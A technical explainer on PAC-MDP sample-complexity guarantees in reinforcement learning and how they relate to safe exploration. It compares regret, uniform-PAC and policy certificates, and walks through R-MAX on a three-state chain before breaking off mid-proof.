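# PAC-MDP guarantees and safe learning: what sample-complexity bounds require and what they promise about safety

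## Markov decision processes, exploration and the meaning of "probably approximately correct"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. At each step the program, called the learner or the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its task is to gather as much reward as possible over time.

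A PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in a "Markov decision process") guarantee is a theorem that a learning program will, with high probability, act near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Researchers on safe learning instead want a guarantee that the program will avoid harm while it is still learning how its environment works. Both lines of research start from the same model of an environment and borrow from a criterion of successful learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984.

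### States, actions and value

*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) defines a finite Markov decision process as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward for taking a in s may also be random, with mean R(s,a). Rewards are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

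S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. A state-action pair is a state together with one action available in it, and a learner has to estimate the outcomes of each pair. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 pairs. Each pair can lead to any of the 100 states, so there are 40,000 transition probabilities.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state. A learning algorithm is also a policy, but not a stationary one, because its choice in a given state also depends on its earlier observations.

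The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π from state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Suppose a policy earns 0.5 at every step and γ = 0.9. Its value is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The maximum reward is 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The discount also determines how far ahead the learner has to look. At γ = 0.9, rewards after step 44 can add at most about 0.1, which is one percent of the maximum value. At γ = 0.99, that point comes at step 458. Some versions of the model replace the discount with a fixed horizon H, so that value is the expected total reward over H steps.

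Results can be confusing to compare because authors scale values differently. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies every discounted value by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so the stream of 0.5s is worth 0.5 instead of 5. Most other authors leave values unscaled. Without this scaling, a tolerated shortfall of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum value when γ = 0.9 but 0.1% when γ = 0.99. Kakade argues that this increasingly strict requirement adds factors of 1/(1 − γ) to the published bounds.

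The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, written V*(s). For a discounted process a single stationary policy achieves V* from every state at once. Anyone who has the full table of transition probabilities and rewards can compute it without gathering any data, because V* satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′)]

The best value of a state, V*, equals the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Value iteration, the textbook method for computing V*, starts with a guess, puts it into the right-hand side of this equation, and repeats with the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

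### Why a learner must explore

In the learning problem, the learner does not have the table. It starts with the lists of states and actions and the discount factor, and it can find out what a state-action pair does only by sampling its outcomes. Suppose the learner has two actions. The familiar one gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, for a value of 5. The untried one might give a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 10, or it might give nothing. Repeating the familiar action provides no information about the other. The learner may therefore forgo half of the attainable value indefinitely unless it tries the other action, and trying it means accepting whatever outcome follows. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

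Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, has no such trade-off because the training set is provided in advance. In reinforcement learning, as Kakade points out, the learner's actions help determine which data it gets. The data are also only partly labelled, since the learner observes an immediate reward but needs to know the long-term consequence. Training and testing are not separate either, so the mistakes the learner makes while learning happen in the real environment.

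How much that last point matters depends on how the learner can access its environment. The hardest case is a single unbroken run, in which the learner can return to an earlier state only by finding a route there. It must cope, in Kakade's phrase, with "any youthful mistakes it makes".

Mistakes matter less in episodic learning, because the learner returns to a start state after a fixed number of steps or on request. That state is either always the same or drawn at random from a fixed distribution. According to Strehl and colleagues, in 1994 Fiechter gave the first proof that a learner could find near-optimal behaviour from a polynomial amount of experience, but the proof relied on an action that reset the learner to its start state. Later algorithms, including E³ and R-MAX, did not need the reset.

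The least restrictive form of access is a generative model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) describes this as a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture slides, *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, add that the queries are independent and can be made at any time. The learner can therefore study a remote state without having to reach it first, and exploration reduces to choosing which pairs to sample and how often.

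A reset or a simulator therefore removes much of the danger of exploring. A helicopter crash in a simulator uses up only one query. A reset confines the effects of a mistake to the episode in which it happened, provided that the system can actually be restored. This is easy in chess, but after a real helicopter crash it requires another helicopter. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that most methods with theoretical guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Kosoy argues that neither is tolerable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot unless a simulation can be trusted to replace the real system.

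That condition is hard to meet. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020) proves that a simulator that is wrong about a single state-action pair can be useless if nobody knows which pair it is. In the worst case, the number of real trajectories the learner needs still grows with the total number of states. The paper also identifies conditions that rule out such cases. The result concerns the amount of real data, not safety as such, but collecting that data in the real environment brings back whatever risk the simulator was supposed to avoid.

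Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by letting a person do the risky part. Kakade cites work by Bagnell and Schneider on an autonomous helicopter, in which a skilled pilot flew it by remote control to collect data. The researchers used the data to fit a model of the dynamics, then planned with that model. The pilot's expertise gave them samples from flight regimes they could not otherwise have reached.

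### Valiant's criterion

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) is about learning to recognise concepts and does not involve actions. A learner receives examples and has to produce a rule that will classify future ones. A finite sample cannot be expected to yield an exactly correct rule, so Valiant's definition of success allows the learner to fall short in two separate ways.

In the modern statement that Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives, an unknown rule f labels every possible object 0 or 1. The learner knows only that f belongs to some specified class of rules. It draws objects independently from an unknown distribution D, sees their correct labels, and outputs a hypothesis h. A PAC learning algorithm must ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

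Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for an object x drawn from D.

This must hold for every distribution D, every f in the class, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ. An efficient algorithm needs only polynomially many examples and polynomial running time.

"Approximately correct" refers to the error parameter ε, and "probably" refers to the confidence parameter δ. The error parameter allows for rare cases, because a learner might have to see every possible object to rule out every exception. The confidence parameter allows for bad luck, since a random sample can be so unrepresentative that even an excellent algorithm will output a poor hypothesis. Valiant used a single parameter for both and remarked that two would be more precise. The name "probably approximately correct" came later, and Strehl and colleagues credit it to Angluin (1988).

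For example, an urn holds a very large number of marbles of at most S types, in unknown proportions, and someone wants a sample whose types account for at least 99 percent of the marbles. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to keep both the uncovered share and the chance of failure below 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, this is about 2,900 draws, however many marbles the urn contains. The criterion allows the sample to miss rare types, and a type that makes up one marble in a million will probably be missing.

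In reinforcement learning, ε becomes a tolerated shortfall in value, so a policy is good enough if its value is at most ε below that of the optimal policy. The parameter δ is still the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) uses a version in which an algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy within ε of optimal after a stated number of episodes. This version keeps Valiant's division between a learning phase, when mistakes don't count, and a finished product. The PAC-MDP definition drops that division and counts the learner's mistakes over its entire run.

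Neither ε nor δ accounts for how bad the worst outcome is. Value is an average over chance outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a policy might earn the full 10 except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing at the start and earning nothing. That chance lowers its value by only 0.01, well within ε = 0.1. At δ = 0.05, one run in twenty may fail to meet the guarantee, and the theorem puts no limit on what happens in that run.

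### Unsafe states, traps and delayed danger

Safety therefore needs its own terms. An unsafe state is one that the learner must not enter, whatever the reward. The designer decides which states are unsafe, and a Markov decision process can still assign them high rewards. In *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) similarly tied safety to states or transitions that can lead to damage, and used a simplified gas turbine simulation as their test case.

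A trap is a set of states that the learner cannot leave and in which even the best policy has a much lower value than it had outside. Traps and unsafe states overlap, but they are not the same. A robot that hits a bystander and drives on has entered an unsafe state but is not in a trap. A rover that rolls undamaged into a crater too steep to climb out of is in a trap, though its designer may never have marked the crater floor as unsafe. A helicopter that crashes has usually entered both an unsafe state and a trap.

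Kosoy gives the smallest example of a trap. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is, while action b moves it permanently to a second state where the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has an optimal value of 10 and the second state has a value of 0. Swapping the effects of a and b gives another environment, which a learner with no prior knowledge cannot distinguish from the first before it acts. Either first action leads to the trap if tried in the wrong environment, so no algorithm does well in both. Better exploration does not help, because the learner needs information from a source other than its own trials.

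Much of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain informally that in such an environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, but that most physical systems would break before the learner had explored them reasonably well.

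A designer who knows which states are unsafe can forbid any action that leads directly into one, such as a step off a cliff. Delayed danger is harder to deal with, because an action that looks harmless can make later harm unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff may be going too fast to stop before the edge while it is still on solid road. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a skier who avoids skiing down into a valley with no lift back up. A rule that only bars the learner from entering unsafe states would allow both the car's approach and the skier's descent. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) notes that a learner that moves only through safe states may still end up in one that offers no safe action.

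A designer can deal with delayed danger by compiling a longer list of forbidden state-action pairs if the aim is certainty, since any action that might lead to disaster can go on the list. This approach fails once some risk is acceptable. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small process in which a safe policy and an unsafe one share the same first action and next state, so neither the action nor the state is safe or unsafe in itself. They argue that how often the learner goes there also matters. If an action has a one percent chance of a fatal outcome, taking it once is a modest risk, but over a hundred repetitions the chance of disaster is 63 percent.

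## How the guarantee is stated

A PAC-MDP guarantee covers the learner's entire run, so its definition must specify which steps count as mistakes. Kakade proposed counting the steps on which the learner is not acting near-optimally, and Strehl and colleagues based the PAC-MDP definition on that count.

### The definition

Suppose a learning algorithm L runs forever in a Markov decision process and produces a random path of states, actions and rewards. Let c_t be the path up to its arrival in state s_t, and let V^L(c_t) be the discounted reward that L can expect from step t onward, given that history. Step t is a counted mistake if

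V^L(c_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

Kakade calls the total number of counted mistakes in the run the sample complexity of exploration. It varies from run to run because the path is random. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1,

Pr[counted mistakes ≤ p(S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ))] ≥ 1 − δ,

where p is a fixed polynomial. In words, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy is worth nearly as much as the optimal policy on all but a polynomial number of steps. Strehl and colleagues call the algorithm "efficient" if its memory and its computation per step are polynomial too.

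The requirement that the bound be polynomial rules out learners that try every policy one by one. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

### What each part of the definition does

V^L is the value of the learning algorithm itself, including any exploration it will do later. For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a learner might receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step except step 100, when it is programmed to try an action that gives a reward of 0 and has no lasting effect. At step 79, that loss is 21 steps away and lowers the learner's value by 0.9²¹, or about 0.11. This is more than ε, so step 79 already counts as a mistake. Every step from there to step 100 counts too, so one bad action produces 22 counted mistakes.

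Bad luck does not count as a mistake. V^L is an expectation, so a learner that follows the optimal policy makes no counted mistakes, however badly the chance outcomes fall. Strehl and colleagues compare their definition with Littlestone's mistake-bound model, in which a learner makes a sequence of predictions and may get only a limited number wrong. In that model, the learner finds out whether each prediction was wrong when it sees the correct answer. A PAC-MDP learner does not know V*, so it cannot tell how many of its permitted mistakes it has already made.

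The definition compares the learner with the optimal policy starting from the learner's current state. Kakade points out that this guarantees near-optimal behaviour only from the states the learner visits, not a near-optimal policy from every state. For example, a delivery robot that never enters the east wing need not know how to cross it. Comparing from the current state also means that a learner that has permanently reduced the reward it can achieve is from then on compared only with the best it can still do.

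Kakade's bound on the number of mistakes does not depend on the length of the run, and the mistakes may come at any time. A learner may act well for a million steps, then reach a part of the environment it has rarely seen and start exploring again. Strehl and colleagues say they place no limitations on "when the algorithm acts poorly or how poorly it acts on those timesteps".

Finally, δ applies once to the whole infinite run. If it applied separately to each step, a learner with δ = 0.05 could fail on an average of 50,000 of its first million steps. *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* (Strehl and Littman, 2005) shows how a fixed δ can cover infinitely many steps. Its algorithm, MBIE, keeps confidence intervals for the rewards and transitions of each state-action pair and recomputes them as data arrive. Any interval may be wrong, so MBIE reduces the permitted chance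 of error after n tries of a pair in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so with the right constant the chances of error over all tries of all pairs add up to at most δ/2.

### Equal counts, unequal losses

Two learners can make the same number of counted mistakes but lose very different amounts of reward. Suppose the environment has a single state and an optimal action that gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 as before. One learner uses an action with reward 0.98 for 1,006 steps, then switches permanently to the optimal action. The other uses an action with reward 0 for 1,000 steps before making the same switch.

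If a habit has k steps left and each step loses g, the shortfall in value is g(1 − 0.9ᵏ)/(1 − 0.9). For the learner earning 0.98, this exceeds 0.1 only while at least seven steps remain, so the last six are not counted and it makes 1,000 counted mistakes. For the learner earning nothing, the shortfall is 1 even on the last step, so it also makes 1,000 counted mistakes. The first learner loses about 20 units of reward in total, and the second loses 1,000.

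A third learner earns 0.991 at every step. Its shortfall is always 0.09, so it never makes a counted mistake, but after a million steps it has lost 9,000 units, more than the other two combined.

| Reward per step before switching | Steps before switching | Counted mistakes | Reward lost in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1,006 | 1,000 | about 20 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.991 | never switches | 0 | 9,000 |

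A designer can reduce the third kind of loss by choosing a smaller ε, but this increases the bound on the number of mistakes. Whatever the value of ε, the only limit on how bad a counted mistake can be is the most that any policy can lose.

### Resets, halting and average reward

Kakade's count replaced several earlier ways of stating efficiency. One of these, from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Fiechter, 1994), requires the learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected value from the initial state is within ε of optimal. The learner must do this in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the maximum reward. It can reset itself to the initial state, and the guarantee does not count any errors it makes before it produces the policy, however severe. The guarantee covers only runs that begin at the initial state.

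Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, removed the need for a reset. In any sufficiently long run, some state must recur often, and that state can serve as a starting point. Their algorithm E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") has two guarantees. With discounting, E³ halts in some state after a polynomial number of steps and, with high probability, has a near-optimal policy from that state. Without discounting, it keeps running, and its average reward approaches that of the best policy that "mixes" within a given time T. A policy mixes in time T if, after T steps of following it, the probability of being in each state is close to its long-run value. A policy that takes a thousand steps to reach its best rewards cannot achieve its long-run average in a hundred, so Kearns and Singh let the number of steps allowed grow with T.

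In *R-MAX*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) likewise promised near-optimal average reward in polynomial time for their simpler algorithm. Severity affects the average, since a step that earns nothing lowers it more than a step that earns 0.98, but enough good steps afterwards will raise it again, however bad the earlier ones were. Kakade thought the difference between E³'s two guarantees was artificial, because the discounted version did not need to halt and a guarantee about the learner's own behaviour could be stated without mixing times.

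Kakade's count still judges the learner by expected future reward. Strehl and Littman wanted a measure based on the rewards the learner actually receives, and defined the average loss over a run of T steps:

average loss = (1/T) Σ [V*(s_t) − (r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{T−t} r_T)], summed over t = 1 to T.

Average loss is the average, over T steps, of the difference between the optimal value of the learner's state at each step and the discounted reward it collected from then on. A learner is PAC in this sense if, for some polynomial T, its average loss is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

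If a learner makes few counted mistakes, its average loss is low, after adjusting for the rewards cut off at the end of the run. The proof splits the steps into two groups. On near-optimal steps, the expected shortfall is at most ε, and over a long run good and bad luck nearly cancel, adding at most another ε to the average. On each counted mistake, the proof assumes the learner loses the maximum value, which is the most it can lose, and it requires a run long enough that these losses add at most ε to the average. For example, if there are 1,000 such steps and the maximum value is 10, they contribute at most 10,000 to the sum, or 0.1 per step over a run of 100,000 steps. The adjusted average loss is therefore at most 3ε, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

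### Best-policy identification and regret

Fiechter's way of stating the goal is still used, under the name best-policy identification. The learner explores for a number of episodes, then outputs one policy, which marks the end of learning. This is what Steier means by a PAC guarantee. It suits a designer who has a simulator, or a trial period in which failures are acceptable. The guarantee does not limit how many bad policies the learner tries before it stops, or how bad they are.

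Regret is the total loss during learning. In an episodic problem the learner follows a policy π_k in episode k. Let Δ_k be the shortfall of that policy, meaning the optimal expected reward for the episode minus the expected reward of π_k. The regret after T episodes is

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

A useful bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. Regret adds up the shortfalls, so one episode with a shortfall of 10 counts as much as a thousand episodes with a shortfall of 0.01. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that in drug treatment this fails to distinguish a rare severe complication from a frequent minor side effect, which a doctor would want to tell apart.

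Low regret is compatible with infinitely many mistakes. Suppose a learner treats one patient per episode and follows the optimal policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it follows the worst policy available, whose expected return is 10 below the optimum. After T episodes it has used the worst policy at most √T times, so its regret is at most 10√T. Good algorithms usually have regret that grows in proportion to √T, but this learner would continue giving some patients the worst treatment forever.

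Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet both criteria if regret is measured in expectation. It cannot keep its expected regret growing more slowly than T and also, for small enough ε, have a finite PAC bound on its mistakes, even when the environment has one state and two actions with unknown chances of reward. To keep its mistakes finite, the learner must eventually stop trying the action that looks worse. In a slightly different environment that action is the better one, but there is a positive probability that unlucky early samples still make the learner abandon it. The learner then loses the same expected reward in every later episode, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T. A regret bound that holds only with high probability avoids the conflict because it may fail on these unlucky runs, as long as their total probability is at most δ.

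Steier's survey claims that sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees. This is plausible for best-policy identification, since a policy picked at random from many episodes with low average regret is probably good. The claim fails for guarantees that bound the number of mistakes, as the learner with bad episodes at 1, 4, 9 and 16 shows.

### Uniform-PAC

An ordinary PAC learner receives ε in advance and may stop improving once it is within ε of optimal. Dann and colleagues note that many algorithms do exactly that. Their alternative, uniform-PAC, covers every accuracy at once. Let N_ε be the number of episodes in which the shortfall exceeds ε. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if

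Pr[for all ε > 0: N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ))] ≥ 1 − δ,

where F is polynomial in all its arguments. The phrase "for all ε" is now inside the probability, so a single run must satisfy the bound at every level.

Suppose that F = 100/ε², where the constant 100 is unrealistically small, and that the maximum shortfall is 10. Then at most 4 episodes may have a shortfall above 5, at most 100 may have one above 1, and at most 10,000 may have one above 0.1. The guarantee therefore allows fewer severe mistakes than mild ones, and it requires the learner to converge to optimal behaviour with probability at least 1 − δ.

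The regret bound follows by adding up the shortfalls level by level instead of episode by episode:

R(T) ≤ ∫ min(T, N_ε) dε, for ε from 0 to the maximum shortfall.

With N_ε ≤ C/ε², the two quantities inside the minimum are equal at ε = √(C/T). The levels below and above that point each contribute at most √(CT), so regret is at most 2√(CT). For C = 100, this bound is 2,000 after 10,000 episodes (0.2 per episode) and 20,000 after a million episodes (0.02 per episode).

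Existing algorithms did not meet the new criterion without changes. Removing the stopping rule from a PAC algorithm is not enough, because its confidence intervals hold for only finitely many episodes. Algorithms designed for regret, such as UCRL2, widen their intervals as log T grows, so they retry every action in every state infinitely often. The intervals in Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, shrink roughly as √((log log n)/n) after n observations, which is slow enough for them to remain valid forever.

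In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that uniform-PAC does not limit when mistakes occur, so a learner that satisfies it could still play a very bad policy in some late round. They instead require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in every round t stays below a function F(δ, t) that falls as t grows, at best roughly as 1/√t. Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data show it to be inferior can achieve this rate. Optimistic algorithms, which value untried actions at an upper bound on what they might be worth, cannot, even though one of them, lil'UCB, is near-optimal by the uniform-PAC standard.

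This criterion gives little protection early on. For one of the elimination algorithms, Liu and colleagues' bound is proportional to √(K ln(Kt/δ)/t), where K is the number of actions and t is the round number. With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring the constant factor, the bound is about 1 at round 100, which permits any policy because rewards lie between 0 and 1. By round 10,000 it is 0.12. The criterion therefore cannot prevent an inexperienced learner from trying a bad treatment, though it can prevent the learner from returning to that treatment after enough experience.

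### Policy certificates

None of these bounds shows, before a particular episode, how good that episode's policy will be. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) requires the learner to output, before each episode k, its policy π_k, an interval for the policy's expected reward, and a number ε_k called the optimality certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval must contain the true expected reward and every ε_k must be at least as large as the true shortfall Δ_k.

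A learner could satisfy that requirement by always reporting the maximum possible shortfall, so the definition also limits either the sum of the certificates or, for every ε, the number of certificates that exceed ε. The second limit is stronger, and it implies a uniform-PAC bound because the true shortfall can exceed ε only when the certificate does.

Optimistic algorithms can produce certificates with little extra computation. They already calculate an upper bound on the reward of the optimal policy, and the same data yield a lower bound on the reward of the current policy. If the upper bound is 8 and the lower bound is 6.5, the certificate is their difference, 1.5. A hospital that tolerates a shortfall of at most 1 would have a doctor choose the treatment for that patient.

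Certificates therefore let a person intervene before the harm occurs, if that person is present and has a better policy available. Early certificates will usually be too large to justify letting the learner act, and a person who overrides it each time may deprive it of the data that would make them smaller. Dann and colleagues also stress that a certificate concerns expected reward, not the outcome of a particular episode. A treatment with a small certified shortfall may still go badly for the patient who receives it. They suggest certificates that account for this variability as future work.

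| Criterion | What it counts or limits | Does severity count? | Does the learner know when it has finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-MDP | Steps with a shortfall above ε | No | No |
| Fiechter's setting with resets | Time needed to output a policy that is near-optimal from the start state | Only in the final policy | Yes, it outputs a policy |
| E³ with discounting | Steps until it halts with a near-optimal policy from its current state | Only in the final policy | Yes, it halts |
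| E³ without discounting; R-MAX as first stated | Steps until average reward is near-optimal | Yes, but later rewards dilute it | Only by reaching the number of steps in the bound |
| Average loss | Actual discounted reward lost, averaged over T steps | Yes, but a longer run dilutes it | Only by reaching the T in the bound |
| Best-policy identification | Episodes before it outputs one policy | Only in the final policy | Yes, it outputs a policy |
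| Regret | Sum of all shortfalls | Yes, as part of the sum | No |
| Uniform-PAC | Episodes with a shortfall above ε, for every ε at once | Yes, larger shortfalls must be rarer | No |
| Uniform last-iterate | Largest shortfall allowed in each round | Yes, in late rounds | Yes, once the bound for the round is below ε |
| Policy certificates | Sum of certificates, or number above each ε | Yes, announced before each episode | Yes, once the certificate is below ε |

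## How an algorithm earns the guarantee: R-MAX step by step

R-MAX is among the simplest algorithms that meet the PAC-MDP definition. Brafman and Tennenholtz built it on one rule, called optimism, under which the learner treats an action in a given state as the best possible until it has tried that action there often enough. The name refers to the maximum reward, which the algorithm's initial model assigns to every action in every state. The version below is the one Strehl and colleagues analyse, with discounting and rewards between 0 and 1.

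### The algorithm

For each state-action pair (s,a), R-MAX records the number of visits n(s,a), the total reward received, and how often each next state followed. It also keeps an action value Q(s,a), which estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The true figure is Q*(s,a). Every action value starts at 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The learner then repeats three operations:

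1. In the current state s, take the action with the highest Q(s,a).
2. If the pair has fewer than m visits so far, record the reward and the next state.
3. If this was the pair's m-th visit, call the pair known and recompute the action values.

The recomputation solves a version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′), if (s,a) is known

Q(s,a) = 1/(1 − γ), if it is not.

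R̂ is the average reward over the first m visits to a state-action pair, and T̂ gives the observed frequencies of the next states in those visits. R-MAX does not use any later data about the pair.

R-MAX solves one model and follows the resulting plan, with no separate exploring mode. If the plan leads to an unknown state-action pair, the learner explores, and otherwise it exploits what it knows. Kearns and Singh's earlier algorithm E³ instead solves two models, one for exploring and one for exploiting, and chooses between them.

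R-MAX needs little computation. It has to recompute its values at most once per state-action pair, and on all other steps it only looks up the best action. With γ = 0.9, 53 rounds of value iteration bring the action values within 0.05 of the exact solution.

### A trace on three states

Our example is a chain of three states with two actions, left and right. In state 1, left keeps the learner in place and gives a reward of 0.2. In state 3, right keeps it in place and gives a reward of 1. Every other action moves the learner one state along the chain and gives no reward. The best policy is always to go right, and with γ = 0.9 the optimal values of the three states are 8.1, 9 and 10. A learner that keeps choosing left in state 1 gets only 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

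The table follows R-MAX from state 1 with m = 2, breaking ties in favour of left.

| Step | State | Q(left) | Q(right) | Action taken | Visits to that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | left | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | left | 2, now known |
| 3 | 1 | 9.2 | 10 | right | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | left | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 9.2 | 10 | right | 2, now known |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 10 | left | 2, now known |
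| 7 | 1 | 8.3 | 9 | right | already known |
| 8 | 2 | 8.1 | 10 | right | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 | left | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.1 | 10 | right | 2, now known |
| 11 | 3 | 10 | 10 | left | 2, now known |
| 12 | 2 | 7.29 | 9 | right | already known |
| 13 | 3 | 8.1 | 10 | right | 1 |
| 14 | 3 | 8.1 | 10 | right | 2, now known |

After step 2, the left action in state 1 is known, and its value falls to 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. The value stays that high because the learner could still switch to the right action, which it has not tried and values at 10. Since 10 is more than 9.2, the learner goes right and reaches state 2. At step 7 both actions in state 1 are known, and the learner goes right because its model contains a route to the untried action in state 2. From step 13 on, it receives a reward of 1 at every step.

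With ε = 0.1, steps 1 to 11 count as mistakes. The learner took the optimal action at steps 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10, but they count too because the exploration still to come lowered the value of its policy. Steps 12 to 14 are not mistakes, even though the action right in state 3 was still unknown at step 13.

Two visits are enough here only because nothing is random. Suppose that right in state 2 works half the time and otherwise leaves the learner where it is. There is a 1 in 4 chance that the first two tries fail. If they do, R-MAX estimates that the action always leaves the learner in state 2, so it returns to state 1 and takes left forever. This gives a value of 2, while the optimal value from state 1 is about 7.4. Since R-MAX has stopped collecting data, it never corrects the error, and every later step counts as a mistake. With m = 10, the chance that every try fails is about 1 in 1,000,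 and the parameter δ has to be large enough to cover the probability of such runs.

Prior knowledge can reduce how much R-MAX explores. Strehl and colleagues allow each action value to start at any U(s,a) that is at least the true value Q*(s,a). The true value of left in state 1 is 7.49, so a designer who knew this could start it at 7.5. The value of right in that state never falls below 8.1, so R-MAX would never take left there. But the starting value must be an upper bound. If the designer mistakenly set the starting value of right in state 2 to 1, the learner would never try it and never discover the reward in state 3.

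### The known state-action MDP and the escape event

Strehl and colleagues use a general theorem to prove that R-MAX is PAC-MDP. The theorem applies to any learner that keeps a table of action values and always takes the action with the highest value.

At each step t, let K be a set of state-action pairs for which the learner's values are sound. For R-MAX, K is the set of known pairs. The theorem allows other choices, as long as K depends only on the learner's history and changes only when the learner changes an action value or takes an action outside K.

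The known state-action MDP is an imaginary environment that agrees with the real one on every pair in K. Any pair outside K leads to an artificial state that the learner can never leave, where it receives (1 − γ)Q(s,a) at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is Q(s,a), so the learner's guess about an unknown pair is correct in the imaginary environment. For example, after step 6 of the trace, choosing right in state 2 would lead to an artificial state where the learner receives a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10.

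The learner cannot construct this environment because it does not have the true probabilities for the pairs in K. It does not need to, because R-MAX plans with an approximation that uses estimated probabilities instead.

An escape event occurs when the learner takes a pair outside K. Until then, the real and imaginary environments are indistinguishable. The trace has 12 escapes, two for each of the six pairs, occurring at every step except 7 and 12.

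### Three conditions and the bound

Let V_t(s) be the highest action value in state s at step t, which is how much reward the learner expects. Let π_t be the policy of always taking the highest-valued action according to the table at step t, and let V_K(s) be the value of that policy in the known state-action MDP. Let V_max be an upper limit on all the action values and on V*. The theorem requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, three conditions hold for all states and steps:

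1. Optimism: V_t(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε. The learner never expects much less than the best policy would deliver.
2. Accuracy: V_t(s) ≤ V_K(s) + ε. If the guesses about unknown pairs were right, the policy would deliver nearly what the learner expects.
3. Limited learning: over the whole run, changes to action values and escapes number at most ζ in total.

The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner's policy is within 4ε of optimal on all but

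O( V_max ζ / (ε(1 − γ)) × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

steps, where O(…) means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets.

The proof uses a planning window of H = ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps, long enough that later rewards are together worth at most ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H is 10 × ln 100, or about 46 steps. Let W be the event that the learner escapes or changes an action value within the window. If W does not happen, the learner follows π_t throughout and visits only state-action pairs on which the two environments agree, so it does as well in the real environment as it would in the imaginary one.

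If W does happen, the difference is at most 2V_max. The factor of 2 is there because a path in the imaginary environment can collect real rewards worth up to V_max and then enter an artificial state worth V_max more. Therefore

V^L(c_t) ≥ V_K(s_t) − ε − 2V_max Pr(W), because the window cuts off at most ε

≥ V_t(s_t) − 2ε − 2V_max Pr(W), by accuracy

≥ V*(s_t) − 3ε − 2V_max Pr(W), by optimism.

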